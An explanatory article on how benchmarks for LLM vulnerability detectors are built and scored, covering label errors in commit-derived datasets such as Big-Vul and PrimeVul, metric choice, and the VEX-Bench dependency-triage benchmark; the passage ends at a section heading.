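# Benchmarking LLM vulnerability detectors: ground truth, class imbalance and the meaning of accuracy

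## What a vulnerability detector is asked, and how its answers are counted

An LLM vulnerability detector uses a large language model (LLM) to read source code and judge whether it contains a security flaw, or whether a known flaw can do harm in a particular project. To benchmark a detector, the benchmark's makers collect cases, label each with the answer they believe is correct, run the detector on all of them and count how often its answers match the labels. The labeled cases are called the benchmark's ground truth, although any label can be wrong because the person, tool or record it came from can be wrong.

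### Flaws and types of flaw

Two public catalogues supply most of the vocabulary. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw. The US research organisation MITRE started CVE in 1999 and CWE in 2006. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, better known as Log4Shell. CWE-798 is a type, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", which MITRE's *New to CWE* explains as a password or key written directly into a product's source code, where administrators cannot change it. Many CVE records can be instances of the same CWE type.

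By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck believes AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the rise.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) require a single CVE identifier for all products that are vulnerable because they share the same flawed code. This matters a good deal for benchmarks because a flaw in a popular library gets one record even if thousands of programs include the library, and somebody still has to work out which of those programs are at risk.

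The same rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to do damage. Research on detectors mostly uses the word more loosely, calling code vulnerable if it contains a security flaw, whether or not an attacker can reach that flaw in a given program. "Exploitable" then means that an attacker can trigger the flaw in a stated project and configuration.

### Three questions

Most studies ask the model whether a piece of code, usually a single function, is vulnerable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviews 227 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025. In 156 of them, the model gave a yes or no. In 90, it had to say which type of flaw the code contained, usually as a CWE number, and in 27 it had to say whether one named type was present. Some studies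 used more than one format. The yes-or-no format is easy to run and score, but a "yes" doesn't identify what is wrong or where, and a function taken out of its program may lack the context that makes it dangerous.

A second question is whether a publicly known flaw in a library affects a particular project that includes it. The question matters because modern programs consist largely of other people's libraries, called dependencies. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot match package names and version numbers against vulnerability databases and raise an alert on a match, which produces a great many false alarms. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents, which are models that can run commands, open files and search the web over many steps, do better. Each agent received a complete project and a CVE identifier, but no advisory text or hint about which files mattered.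 The median project had about 273,000 lines, too many for an agent to read in full.

The third question is open-ended. The detector must find whatever flaws a repository contains, without being given a suspect function or a CVE, and it answers with a list of findings or a written report. Of the three questions, this is the closest to what a human security auditor does.

### Vulnerable, reachable, exploitable

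Suppose an image library has a resizing function that writes past the end of its memory whenever an image's header gives a false width. Three programs include the library. An accounting package uses it to draw charts and never calls the resizing function. A weather app calls the function once, at startup, to shrink a logo that its developers ship with the app. A dating site calls the function on every photo that members upload.

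The function is vulnerable in all three cases because the code is the same. It is reachable in the weather app and on the dating site, where some chain of calls leads to it. It is exploitable only on the dating site, because that is the only case in which a stranger chooses the header. If the weather app's next version lets users load their own logo, the flaw becomes exploitable there too, even if the library's code hasn't changed.

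Shi and colleagues gave their annotators rules that follow the same logic. A project counts as affected only if the vulnerable version is present, the project uses the flawed functionality, a plausible input or execution path leads to it, and nothing in the repository blocks the attack. For example, the workflow tool Apache Airflow depended on a library with a known flaw, CVE-2023-47248, but a configuration switch disabled the dangerous behaviour by default, so the annotators marked Airflow as not affected.

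Reachability is the part that conventional tools can check automatically, but checking it removes only some of their errors. Shi and colleagues ran Google's OSV-Scanner on the 30 cases in their set that involve Go projects, 7 of which the annotators had labelled as affected. The counts here follow from the percentages they published. When the scanner only matched versions, it flagged 29 cases, including all 7 affected ones and 22 false alarms. Turning on its reachability analysis reduced the false alarms to 15 but also made it miss one affected case. Much of the remaining error comes from the tools' maps of which functions call which, since 70% of the false alarms from reachability tools concerned code that the annotators judged unreachable. The rest had other causes, such as a setting that the project leaves off.

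Whether attackers are actually using a flaw is a different target again. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the wild, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws with reliable evidence of attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* expressly rules out exploitability as a criterion for entry.

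### Two kinds of pair

Benchmark papers often speak of "pairs", and the word covers two quite different things.

A matched pair is two nearly identical pieces of code, one vulnerable and one safe, usually the same function before and after a fix. For the image library, it would be the resizing function before and after the maintainers added a line that checks the width. Matched pairs test whether a detector's answer depends on the difference that makes one version safe. A detector that merely reacts to risky-looking code, such as anything that copies memory, will give the same answer for both versions and get one wrong. The PairVul dataset contains matched pairs built from Linux kernel CVEs.

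A project–vulnerability pair consists of a software project and a known vulnerability in one of its dependencies, labelled "affected" or "not affected". The library's CVE forms one pair with the dating site, labelled "affected", and another with the accounting package, labelled "not affected". Here the detector is told about the flaw and must work out whether the project uses the dependency in a way that exposes it to that flaw.

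The two designs can have opposite correct answers for the same code. In 38 of the 75 cases in VEX-Bench, the vulnerable function is in the project's dependencies, but nothing in the project calls it. A function-level detector would be right to answer "vulnerable", but "affected" would be the wrong answer for the project–vulnerability pair. A good score on matched pairs is therefore weak evidence that a detector can triage dependency alerts. A good triage score is also weak evidence that a detector would do well on matched pairs, because triage starts from a flaw that someone else has already found.

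### The four cells

For any yes-or-no question, scoring begins with a count. A case that the ground truth labels vulnerable (or exploitable) is a positive, and a case that it labels safe (or not exploitable) is a negative. The detector either flags a case or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes. The table that holds them is the confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 100 functions:

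| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled vulnerable | 15 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Labelled safe | 10 (false positives) | 70 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

All the common scores are ratios of these numbers.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right: (15 + 70) / 100 = 85%.
- Recall is the share of all positives, meaning all the cases labelled vulnerable, that it flags: 15 / 20 = 75%. One minus recall is the false negative rate, here 25%.
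- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 15 / 25 = 60%. One minus precision is the false discovery rate, here 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags: 10 / 80 = 12.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

"False positive rate" and "false discovery rate" are easy to confuse because both count the same 10 mistaken alarms. The false positive rate divides them by the 80 safe functions, which gives 12.5%, and the false discovery rate divides them by the 25 alarms, which gives 40%. A detector's maker can truthfully advertise the 12.5%, even though 40% of the alarms a developer has to read are mistaken.

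The F1 formula leaves out the 70 true negatives, so a detector gets no F1 credit for the safe code it correctly does not flag.

The base rate is the share of cases that are truly positive, which is 20% in the table. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row, so they do not depend on the base rate. Accuracy and precision combine both rows, so the same detector can score very differently on them where vulnerable code is rarer.

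The choice of score can decide which model ranks first. On VEX-Bench, where 22 of the 75 cases are labelled "affected", OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 89.3% against 88.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus had the higher F1, at 81.6% against 79.9%. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so neither ranking means much. The counts behind the scores are more informative. The published averages imply that Opus found about 19 of the 22 affected cases and raised about 6 false alarms, while GPT-5.5 found 16 and raised about 2. A team most concerned about missing flaws would probably prefer Opus, while one that already gets too many alerts would probably prefer GPT-5.5.

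Some runs do not fit the table because the agent runs out of time or replies with something other than an allowed label. Shi and colleagues counted both as failures. This is defensible, but it means that a low score can reflect slowness as well as wrong answers. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, hit the ten-minute limit in 12% of its runs, mostly because its servers responded slowly.

When a detector is asked an open question about a whole repository, its answers are harder to score. Graders can compare its reported findings with a list of known flaws, but there is no agreed list of all the places where it rightly reported nothing. Accuracy and the false positive rate both depend on the number of these true negatives, so neither can be calculated until somebody decides what counts as a case.

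### From test suites to agents

The earliest widely used collections were synthetic. The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD) dates from 2006 and mixes production code with artificial and academic samples. It includes the Juliet test suites, which are small programs deliberately written to contain known flaw patterns. The C and C++ suite has 64,099 files covering 118 CWE types. Labels for planted flaws are among the most reliable, since whoever planted the flaw knows where it is. However, as Kaniewski and colleagues note, synthetic code is simple and repetitive and may not resemble real software.

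From about 2019 researchers turned to real projects and mined their histories for security fixes, treating the code before a fix as vulnerable and the code after it as safe. This yielded very large datasets, mostly of C and C++ functions. Devign (2019) and Big-Vul (2020) became the standard choices, with 53 and 50 of the 227 reviewed studies using them. Later sets such as PrimeVul (2024) merged earlier ones, removed duplicates and tightened the labelling. The collections differ enormously in size and make-up, as the figures from Kaniewski and colleagues show, with VEX-Bench added for comparison:

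| Collection | Year | One case is | Cases | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 2019 | a function | 48,687 | 48.0% |
| Big-Vul | 2020 | a function | 264,919 | 4.5% |
| PrimeVul | 2024 | a function | 235,768 | 2.9% |
| PairVul | 2024 | a function (half of a matched pair) | 8,628 | 50.0% |
| VEX-Bench | 2026 | a project–vulnerability pair | 75 | 29.3% |

Once models could work as agents, a yes-or-no answer about an isolated function looked like a poor test of what they could do. Cybench (2025) borrowed the format of hacking contests, in which the agent breaks into a small system with planted flaws and recovers a hidden string. CVE-Bench, CyberGym, SEC-bench and BountyBench moved to real software. Their cases came from past CVEs, automated bug-finding reports or bug-bounty disclosures, and agents had to find, exploit or repair the flaw. Such tasks allow a new kind of evidence,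 because graders can run the program and see whether an attack works. VEX-Bench instead relied on experts reading the code. Its annotators spent roughly half an hour on each case, which largely explains why it has only 75 cases.

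## Labels taken from security fixes

VEX-Bench's annotators spent half an hour on each case. At that pace, one person would need about 66 years of full-time work to label the 264,919 functions in Big-Vul. Makers of large collections therefore take their labels from developers' existing records. When developers repair a flaw, they save the changes in the project's history as a commit, with a short message. A commit that repairs a vulnerability is called a fixing commit, and it shows which code somebody thought needed changing.

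### From a fix to a label

Big-Vul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul all use roughly the same method. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, describe their version of it:

1. They collected fixing commits from two websites that track security issues, Snyk and Red Hat's Bugzilla. The makers of the other three sets started from CVE entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that adds descriptions and links to CVE records.
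2. They threw out commits that had introduced a flaw instead of fixing one. To find these, they searched the discussion for phrases such as "first included" and read every commit that changed ten or more functions.
3. They took every function that a remaining commit had changed, and labelled the earlier version vulnerable and the later version safe.
4. They labelled all the unchanged functions in the same files safe.
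5. They removed exact duplicates.

This turned 7,514 commits into 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 safe ones. Nobody had to decide whether a particular function was vulnerable, because the third step assumes that every function changed by a fix was vulnerable. The average commit contributed 2.5 vulnerable functions to DiverseVul and 3.1 to Big-Vul, so many of the labels depend on that assumption.

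### Four ways the method fails

In the image library example, the maintainers fix the resizing function, which trusts a false width, by adding a check on the width. The check depends on how much memory is available, so they also add a parameter to the function and update the two functions that call it. They re-indent a fourth function in the same file. The method labels all four functions vulnerable, but only the resizing function is.

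Commits that fix vulnerabilities often include unrelated changes. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a ThingsBoard commit whose message lists new checks against cross-site scripting, a licence correction, an added test and the removal of redundant imports. The paper also sorts 136 changes unrelated to security that were found in supposed fixing commits. Of these, 56 concerned tests, 52 were ordinary bug fixes or features, 20 adapted other code to the fix, 7 tidied code and 1 updated documentation. When Chen and colleagues checked samples of labels by hand, 4% of those from DiverseVul and 6% of those from the three older sets came from functions in which only the whitespace had changed.

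The method also fails when a flaw spans several functions. One function may free a piece of memory and another may use it afterwards, and neither looks wrong alone. Or one function may contain a faulty write while the developers put the missing check in its caller. The method then labels the caller vulnerable and, if both functions are in the same file, labels the one with the faulty write safe. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) cites earlier work in which about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied were patched in a different function from the one where the flaw takes effect.

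Sometimes a keyword search or a bad link leads to a commit that is not a security fix. Li and colleagues found a commit from a computer game that a search had picked up because its message contained the word "attack"; the change concerned the rules for attacking peaceful towns. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that Big-Vul's makers had traced most reports for the Chromium browser to the wrong place, because Chromium's developers don't host the project on GitHub. Chromium supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions.

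Finally, the software that extracts functions from their files can cut them in the wrong place. In the copy of Big-Vul that Croft and colleagues used, 33,246 of 188,636 functions were incomplete. Nearly all of these lacked only the start, usually a return type written on its own line, but 273 were missing their end. A function cut off before its faulty line keeps the label "vulnerable" even though it no longer contains the flaw. This looks like the least serious of the four problems, since Croft and colleagues found no significant difference in a detector's performance when it was trained with or without incomplete functions.

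### Checking the labels by hand

Several teams have drawn random samples of functions labelled vulnerable, read the code and the fix, and counted how many labels they agreed with.

Croft and colleagues took 70 functions from each of four datasets, and two of them judged each function independently before discussing disagreements. They accepted 54% of the labels in Big-Vul, 80% in Devign, 29% in D2A and 100% in the synthetic Juliet suite. Later papers often repeat their summary that 20–71% of vulnerability labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The 71% comes from D2A, whose labels come from running a static analyser (a program that scans source code for suspicious patterns) before and after bug fixes and counting any warning that disappeared as a vulnerability. The range is 20–46% for Devign and Big-Vul, which were built directly from fixing commits.

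Chen and colleagues read 50 functions from DiverseVul and 50 from a pool of Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul to check their labels. They judged the labels correct for 60% of the DiverseVul functions and 36% of the pooled ones.

The most widely copied figures come from a table in the 2024 PrimeVul paper that compares earlier datasets. The share of correct labels ranges from 24% for CodeXGLUE's copy of Devign and 25% for Big-Vul to 94% for SVEN, a hand-selected set of 803 vulnerable functions. Three annotators checked 50 functions from each dataset newly examined for the paper, but the figures for Big-Vul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul come from Chen and colleagues. The 25% for Big-Vul therefore rests only on the Big-Vul functions in Chen and colleagues' pooled sample, and their published percentages are consistent with 8 correct labels out of 32.

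Risse and colleagues drew the largest samples, with 100 functions from each of three datasets. Two researchers spent more than 150 hours on them, with a limit of 15 minutes per function before they gave up or turned to discussion. They judged 39 functions in Big-Vul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul to be truly vulnerable. The errors had different causes in each set:

| Why the label was wrong | Big-Vul | Devign | DiverseVul |
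|---|---|---|---|
| The commit did not fix a vulnerability | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| The function changed only to fit the real fix | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| The change had nothing to do with the fix | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 61 | 50 | 35 |

DiverseVul evidently identified real fixing commits well, since only one error in the sample came from a wrong commit. But it labelled every function those commits changed as vulnerable, so a third of its labels were still wrong, and better sources of commits can't fix that.

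All these audits relied on people reading code, though *VulValidate* (2026) reports checking 35,849 such labels by running the programs. The hand audits also covered only functions labelled vulnerable, so their figures don't apply to the far larger number labelled safe.

### Why the audits disagree

The same dataset can look respectable or terrible, depending on who checked it.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | PrimeVul's makers | Risse and colleagues |
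|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 54% (38 of 70) | 25% (about 8 of 32) | – | 39% (39 of 100) |
| Devign | 80% (56 of 70) | – | 24% (12 of 50) | 47% (47 of 100) |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% (30 of 50) | – | 65% (65 of 100) |

Small samples account for some of the spread. If 8 of 32 labels are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 13% to 42%. For 38 of 70, it is 43% to 65%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the spread for Big-Vul.

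The bigger reason is that the auditors used different criteria. Croft and colleagues checked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability. They accepted functions that contained only part of a flaw, could accept functions that merely called a vulnerable one, and counted unresolved cases as correct. Chen and colleagues rejected callers and any function whose own code did not reveal the flaw.

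The share of correct labels in Big-Vul depends on which functions count as "vulnerable". Chen and colleagues read a sample of 32 functions and found 25% of the labels correct. About 5 of the functions held part of a flaw that was spread over several functions, and counting these as vulnerable raises the share to 41%. Another 3 had changed only to stay consistent with the fix. Counting these as well raises it to 50%, close to the 54% that Croft and colleagues found, so the two teams disagree mostly about the definition rather than the code.

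Risse and colleagues offered two explanations for why their results differed from those of Croft and colleagues. The first is that the two studies treated callers differently, which is consistent with the difference in results. The second is that Croft and colleagues included functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right. The second explanation seems mistaken, because Croft and colleagues write that they checked only the vulnerable class.

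The figures for Devign are harder to reconcile. If Risse and colleagues had accepted all 19 functions that changed only to fit the real fix, they would have reached 66%, still well short of 80%. Most of their other objections were that the commit had not fixed a vulnerability. Devign's functions come from the video library FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU, and two competent people could easily disagree about whether a repaired crash in such a program was a security flaw. The teams also describe Devign's construction differently. Chen and colleagues say that three security researchers spent about 600 hours reviewing the commits by hand after a keyword search, while Risse and colleagues mention only the keyword search.

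Even people who follow the same labelling rules sometimes disagree. The two researchers who labelled functions for Risse and colleagues gave the same first answer in 82% of cases.

The strict rule is fairer for a benchmark that gives a detector one function at a time. Under the lenient rule, the benchmark records a miss when the detector correctly labels a harmless caller as safe.

### Can anyone judge a function on its own?

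After removing the wrong labels, Risse and colleagues were left with 151 vulnerable functions. They found that a reader could not identify any of them as vulnerable from the function alone.

One of their examples, from DiverseVul, is CVE-2021-29599. The function splits an array into equal parts by dividing by the number of parts, and the program crashes if that number is zero. If every caller checks for zero first, the function is harmless, but its own code doesn't show whether they do.

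In 73 of the 151 cases, the missing information was the behaviour of a function that the vulnerable one called. In most of the rest, it was the value of an argument, as in the division example. A few cases depended on global settings, type definitions or the machine the program ran on.

Risse and colleagues then tested the reverse case, taking 90 functions labelled safe and trying to invent a plausible surrounding program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. A function's text is therefore compatible with both labels in most cases, and they conclude that vulnerability detection should not be framed as a yes-or-no question about a function in isolation. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed used this framing, and all 81 came from leading security and software engineering venues between 2020 and 2024.

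Risse and colleagues required certainty, but one could reasonably reply that a detector only needs to estimate which functions are likely to be vulnerable. A function that divides by an unchecked argument is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks the argument first, even if you need to see the callers to be sure about either. A detector that has learned which callers are common in real software could do much better than chance without seeing the actual callers.

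To see whether a crude method could explain the high scores of published detectors, Risse and colleagues trained a classifier using only the number of times each word appeared in a function. Without word order, it could not follow what the code did. Its F1 score was still 86% on Big-Vul, against 96% for the best published detector, and 62% on Devign, against 68%. Much of the signal in those two datasets apparently lies in vocabulary. On DiverseVul the classifier scored only 11%, against 48% for the best detector, so word counts don't work well on every dataset. The experiment also can't show that the published detectors rely on word counts, only that they could achieve most of their scores on Big-Vul and Devign by doing so.

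The team's suggested remedies include letting a detector decline to answer, giving it the whole repository, or asking it to produce a program or test case in which the flaw occurs. The last is the most demanding but would remove most of the ambiguity, because someone could check the detector's proposed conditions against the real program.

### PrimeVul's two rules

PrimeVul uses the same basic method but is much stricter about which functions can inherit the label. It combines the commits from Big-Vul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul, but leaves out Devign because too many of its commits turned out to be unrelated to security. A function then has to satisfy at least one of two rules.

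- Under the first rule, it must be the only function that the fixing commit changed.
- Under the second, the NVD's description of the CVE must name the function, or must name its file when the commit changed no other function in that file.

If no function in a commit passed either rule, they dropped the whole commit.

In the image library, the first rule would reject all four changed functions. The second would keep the resizing function if the CVE description named it, but still reject its callers and the re-indented function. In the dataset makers' own samples of 50, 86% of the labels from the first rule were correct, as were 92% from the second. Applying the rules left 6,968 vulnerable functions. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) still uses the dataset's 5,480 matched pairs as the common test for comparing detectors.

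The two rules address different errors. The first removes functions that developers changed only to fit the real fix. Such functions were the largest group of errors that Risse and colleagues found in Big-Vul and DiverseVul. This rule does not check whether the commit was a security fix. The second links a function to the CVE description of the flaw, so it works only where a CVE exists and its description is specific.

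Both rules also change what the benchmark contains. Chen and colleagues had counted 41,377 distinct vulnerable functions in an overlapping pool that also included Devign and a smaller set called ReVeal. PrimeVul has about a sixth as many. Much of what its makers dropped was mislabelled, but they also dropped real flaws whose fixes spanned several functions, unless the CVE description named the function or file. PrimeVul is therefore a cleaner test on flaws with small, local fixes, and a detector's score on it may not carry over to flaws with more complicated fixes. The rules also don't supply missing context, so a correctly labelled function can still be impossible to judge on its own.

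### Asking a language model to read the commit

Many security fixes never receive a CVE, so PrimeVul's second rule doesn't cover them. Li and colleagues, who built CleanVul, used an LLM to sort the changes instead. They searched more than five million GitHub commits by keyword and found 43,029 changed functions. They then removed test code, which they identified by file and function names. The LLM read each remaining function before and after the change, together with the commit message and the other functions in the commit, and scored from 0 to 4 how clearly the change fixed a vulnerability.

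To measure the effect, they labelled 487 of the changes by hand. Only 28.7% were security fixes, but the share was 90.6% among changes with a score of 3 or more and 97.3% among those with a score of 4. Without the simple name filter, the last two figures were 76.5% and 78.0%.

If 28.7% of the 43,029 changes were real fixes, there were about 12,300 of them. The set with scores of 3 or more contains 8,198 changes, of which about 7,400 should be real, so the strict filter discarded around 40% of the genuine fixes. That loss may be worthwhile when training a detector, but it is more worrying when testing one, because the remaining fixes are those an LLM could easily recognise. The filter had access to the repair and the message, which a detector doesn't get, but the selection probably still favours obvious flaws.

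The 90.6% also can't be compared directly with the lower figures for Big-Vul, because Li and colleagues checked whether a change helped fix a vulnerability. That is a more lenient test than checking whether the function itself was the source of the flaw.

A follow-up, *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025), merged seven collections, including CleanVul and PrimeVul, and used LLMs in three roles to check the result. An "auditor" judged whether each change was a real fix, a "critic" looked for mistakes in that judgement, and a third model weighed the two and gave a score. The resulting training set, TitanVul, has 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes.

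Before that step they had removed 94% of Big-Vul's pairs because the code was identical before and after the commit. These are almost certainly the functions labeled "safe", so the figure isn't an error rate. About 94% of the functions in that copy of Big-Vul have that label, mostly because the commit left them unchanged.

The companion test set, BenchVul, covers MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous CWE types, with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixed ones for each. Where there were too few real examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated new ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o checked them. One researcher reviewed every pair, and seven others reread a sample of 275 and judged 253 (92%) correct. To count as correct, a pair had to show a real flaw of the stated type that a reader could understand from the function alone.

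That last condition is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of 151 vulnerable functions could be judged alone. The synthetic examples explain part of the difference, since an LLM can write a function to be self-contained. The standards probably differ as well. Most reviewers would see a clear flaw in a function that pastes its argument into a database query, but Risse and colleagues would want to know whether the callers had cleaned the argument first.

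Li and colleagues used BenchVul to compare training sets. UniXcoder, a small code model, reached 77.6% accuracy when they trained and tested it on different parts of Big-Vul, but only 51.9% on BenchVul, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained it on TitanVul, it scored 58.4% on held-out TitanVul functions and 76.7% on BenchVul. They credit TitanVul's cleaner labels, and the comparison with Big-Vul supports this explanation. But BenchVul is probably an easier test, since the model did so much better on it than on unseen functions from its own training source. Adding LLM-written examples to the training data raised accuracy on BenchVul to 87.4%. Some of that gain may come from learning the generator's style, because the same procedure had produced part of BenchVul, though the two sets shared no examples.

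## Labels from expert review of projects and known vulnerabilities

A fixing commit shows which code in a library was faulty, but not which programs that include the library are at risk. Somebody has to examine each program to determine that, and VEX-Bench produced its labels this way in 2026.

### From pull requests to 75 cases

Shi and colleagues began with the 100 most-starred GitHub repositories that had one of four permissive licences. From these they collected every pull request opened after 2021 whose title or description named a CVE. A pull request is a proposed change that developers can discuss before they merge it into the project. Many had nothing to do with a vulnerable dependency, so the team applied three filters:

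- They dropped pull requests that changed only test or example files.
- They dropped those that named more than five CVEs.
- They kept only those that changed a file listing the project's dependencies, such as `go.mod` or `pom.xml`.

The third filter accounted for most of the exclusions. A changed dependency file is good evidence that the project includes the library, but it isn't proof. In one case that passed the filters, from the Java framework Apache Dubbo, the annotators found that the vulnerable module was not among the project's dependencies.

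Five members of the research team with experience in software engineering and security then labelled the candidates. For each case they had a snapshot of the project, the CVE identifier and the pull request. They read the dependency files, the public advisory, the library's own fix where they could find it, and the parts of the project that might use the flawed code. The result was 75 project–vulnerability pairs (30 in Go, 25 in Java and 20 in Python) from 35 projects, covering 67 CVEs.

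### Why a pull request is not a label

Developers often reject an update because it would break something, or accept one because updating is easy, so counting merged pull requests as "affected" and rejected ones as "not affected" would have taken much less work but produced some wrong labels.

*Understanding the Threats of Upstream Vulnerabilities to Downstream Projects*, by Wu, Yu and colleagues, describes two projects in Maven, the main package system for Java, that would be labelled wrongly if labels were based on whether developers updated a vulnerable library. The library, Commons IO, handles files and contains the flaw CVE-2021-29425. The developers of github-api updated it even though their project could not reach the flawed function. The pmd-core project could reach the function, but its developers did nothing.

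The same study found that 86.0% of actively maintained projects eventually moved off the vulnerable version, after 270 days on average. Most probably did not update because of the flaw. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*. They read a sample of 171 pull requests and issues linked to such updates and found that only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Even in VEX-Bench, where every pull request mentions a CVE, only three of the 75 include discussion of whether an attacker could exploit it.

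### Why a scanner's verdict is not a label

Version matching raises false alerts because it ignores how a project uses a library. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two popular scanners on 16 repositories and checked all 113 alerts by hand. They confirmed nine by finding the vulnerable code in the project. The remaining 92.0% is a false discovery rate, though they call it a "false positive rate". Ten of the alerts concerned one version of the Ruby library activesupport, in a project that never loaded the vulnerable modules.

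Version matching can also miss affected projects. The percentages that Shi and colleagues published imply that the scanner Trivy flagged only 13 of the 22 affected cases in VEX-Bench. Trivy failed to analyse three repositories, so at least six of its nine misses came from repositories it did analyse.

Reachability analysis, which looks like a better substitute, can still be wrong because a tool's call graph (its map of which functions call one another) can miss calls that happen. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) tested this in *When Static Reachability Says No* by running two Python programs and recording which functions executed. Their pipeline, which used the code analyser Joern, had marked 123 functions as unreachable in the terminal recorder asciinema and 24 in Sublist3r. When the programs ran, 113 of the 123 and 19 of the 24 executed.

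Most of the missing calls were to functions or classes that the program had stored in a variable, which is common in Python, or were implicit. For example, reading certain properties of an object can run a function without any visible call. When the tool misses a call, it also misses any functions that can be reached only through that call. Adding four missing calls to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

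These error rates are probably unusually high, because the researchers picked two programs for which Joern's call graphs differed from hand-built ones. The functions also belonged to the programs, not to their dependencies. But any path to a flaw in a library has to pass through the program's own functions first, so the same gaps would hide vulnerable dependencies.

A call graph can also raise false alarms, since it may include paths that the program never takes. In pmd-core, three conditions must hold before the program reaches the flaw in Commons IO. Wu and colleagues found more than ten such conditions on over a quarter of the reachable paths in their Maven data.

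To decide which functions the tool should look for, Wu and colleagues counted every existing function that the fixing commit had changed or deleted as vulnerable. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023), another study of Maven, also identified vulnerable functions from the lines that the fix had changed. The assumption that every changed function is vulnerable led to many wrong labels in Big-Vul. Here, it makes a project appear to reach the flaw if it calls a function that the fix only re-indented.

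Go has a public database that lists vulnerable functions, but govulncheck, a tool that uses it, still found only two of the seven affected Go cases in VEX-Bench. The tool can only analyse projects that build successfully, and it completed 19 of the 30 Go cases.

### The VEX format

The benchmark takes its name and labels from the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a machine-readable format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a product. *Vexed by VEX tools* compares tools on the product, vulnerability and status fields of VEX statements.

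CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) allows four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. A "not affected" statement can also give one of five reasons:

- The product doesn't include the vulnerable component.
- It includes the component, but not the vulnerable code.
- The vulnerable code never runs.
- An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code.
- Protections built into the product block the attack.

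Software suppliers usually write VEX statements, so benchmark builders could collect them as ready-made labels. CISA describes the statements as assertions that a reader may accept or reject, and some readers doubt them. Participants at a summit of government practitioners, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025), pointed out that the large companies that lead in producing VEX statements have an interest in reporting that their own products are unaffected.

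Shi and colleagues adapted the format into four reasons of their own. The table gives a case from the benchmark for each.

| Reason for "not affected" | What the annotator must establish | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Code not present | No dependency file or copied source contains the vulnerable module | CVE-2024-7254 in Apache Dubbo |
| Code not reachable | The module is there, but no path from the project's code leads to the vulnerable function | CVE-2025-55752 in Alibaba's Nacos |
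| Requires configuration | The code is reachable, but the attack needs a setting that is off by default | CVE-2023-47248 in Apache Airflow |
| Requires environment | The code is reachable, but the attack needs an operating system, hardware feature or service that the project does not set up | CVE-2024-47535 in Presto |

The benchmark's four reasons don't cover everything on CISA's list, such as the attacker being unable to control the input. That reason fits the weather app, which calls the flawed resizing function only on a logo that its developers supply.

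The instructions to the agents list 12 possible answers, including several kinds of built-in protection, but only "vulnerable" and the four reasons in the table count. Any other answer scores as a failure, so an agent can follow its instructions, give an answer that correctly implies the project is not affected, and still get no credit.

### Working a case through to its label

The instructions include a worked example about Pillow, a Python image library. Versions before 10.3.0 have a flaw in the `ImageMath.eval` function, and the question is whether the flaw affects a project that uses Pillow.

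1. Is the vulnerable code present? The project's dependency file asks for version 9.5 or a later release in the 9 series, and its lockfile, which records the exact versions in use, lists 9.5.0. The vulnerable code is present, so the first reason doesn't apply.
2. Can the project reach it? A text search for "ImageMath" in the project's source finds nothing. The project uses only Pillow's `Image` module, where it calls one function to open a picture and another to make a thumbnail. Neither leads to `ImageMath.eval`, so the label is "code not reachable".

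The analysis ends there because the agents must take the first reason on the list that applies. If the project had called `ImageMath.eval`, the agents would next have looked for a setting that disables the call. In the Airflow case, that step meant finding the switch, confirming that it was off by default and checking that no other code turned it on.

The Pillow answer is probably right, but the search behind it covers only the project's own source. It would miss calls to `ImageMath.eval` made through another library, and code that builds the module's name while the program runs.

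### When two reasons are true

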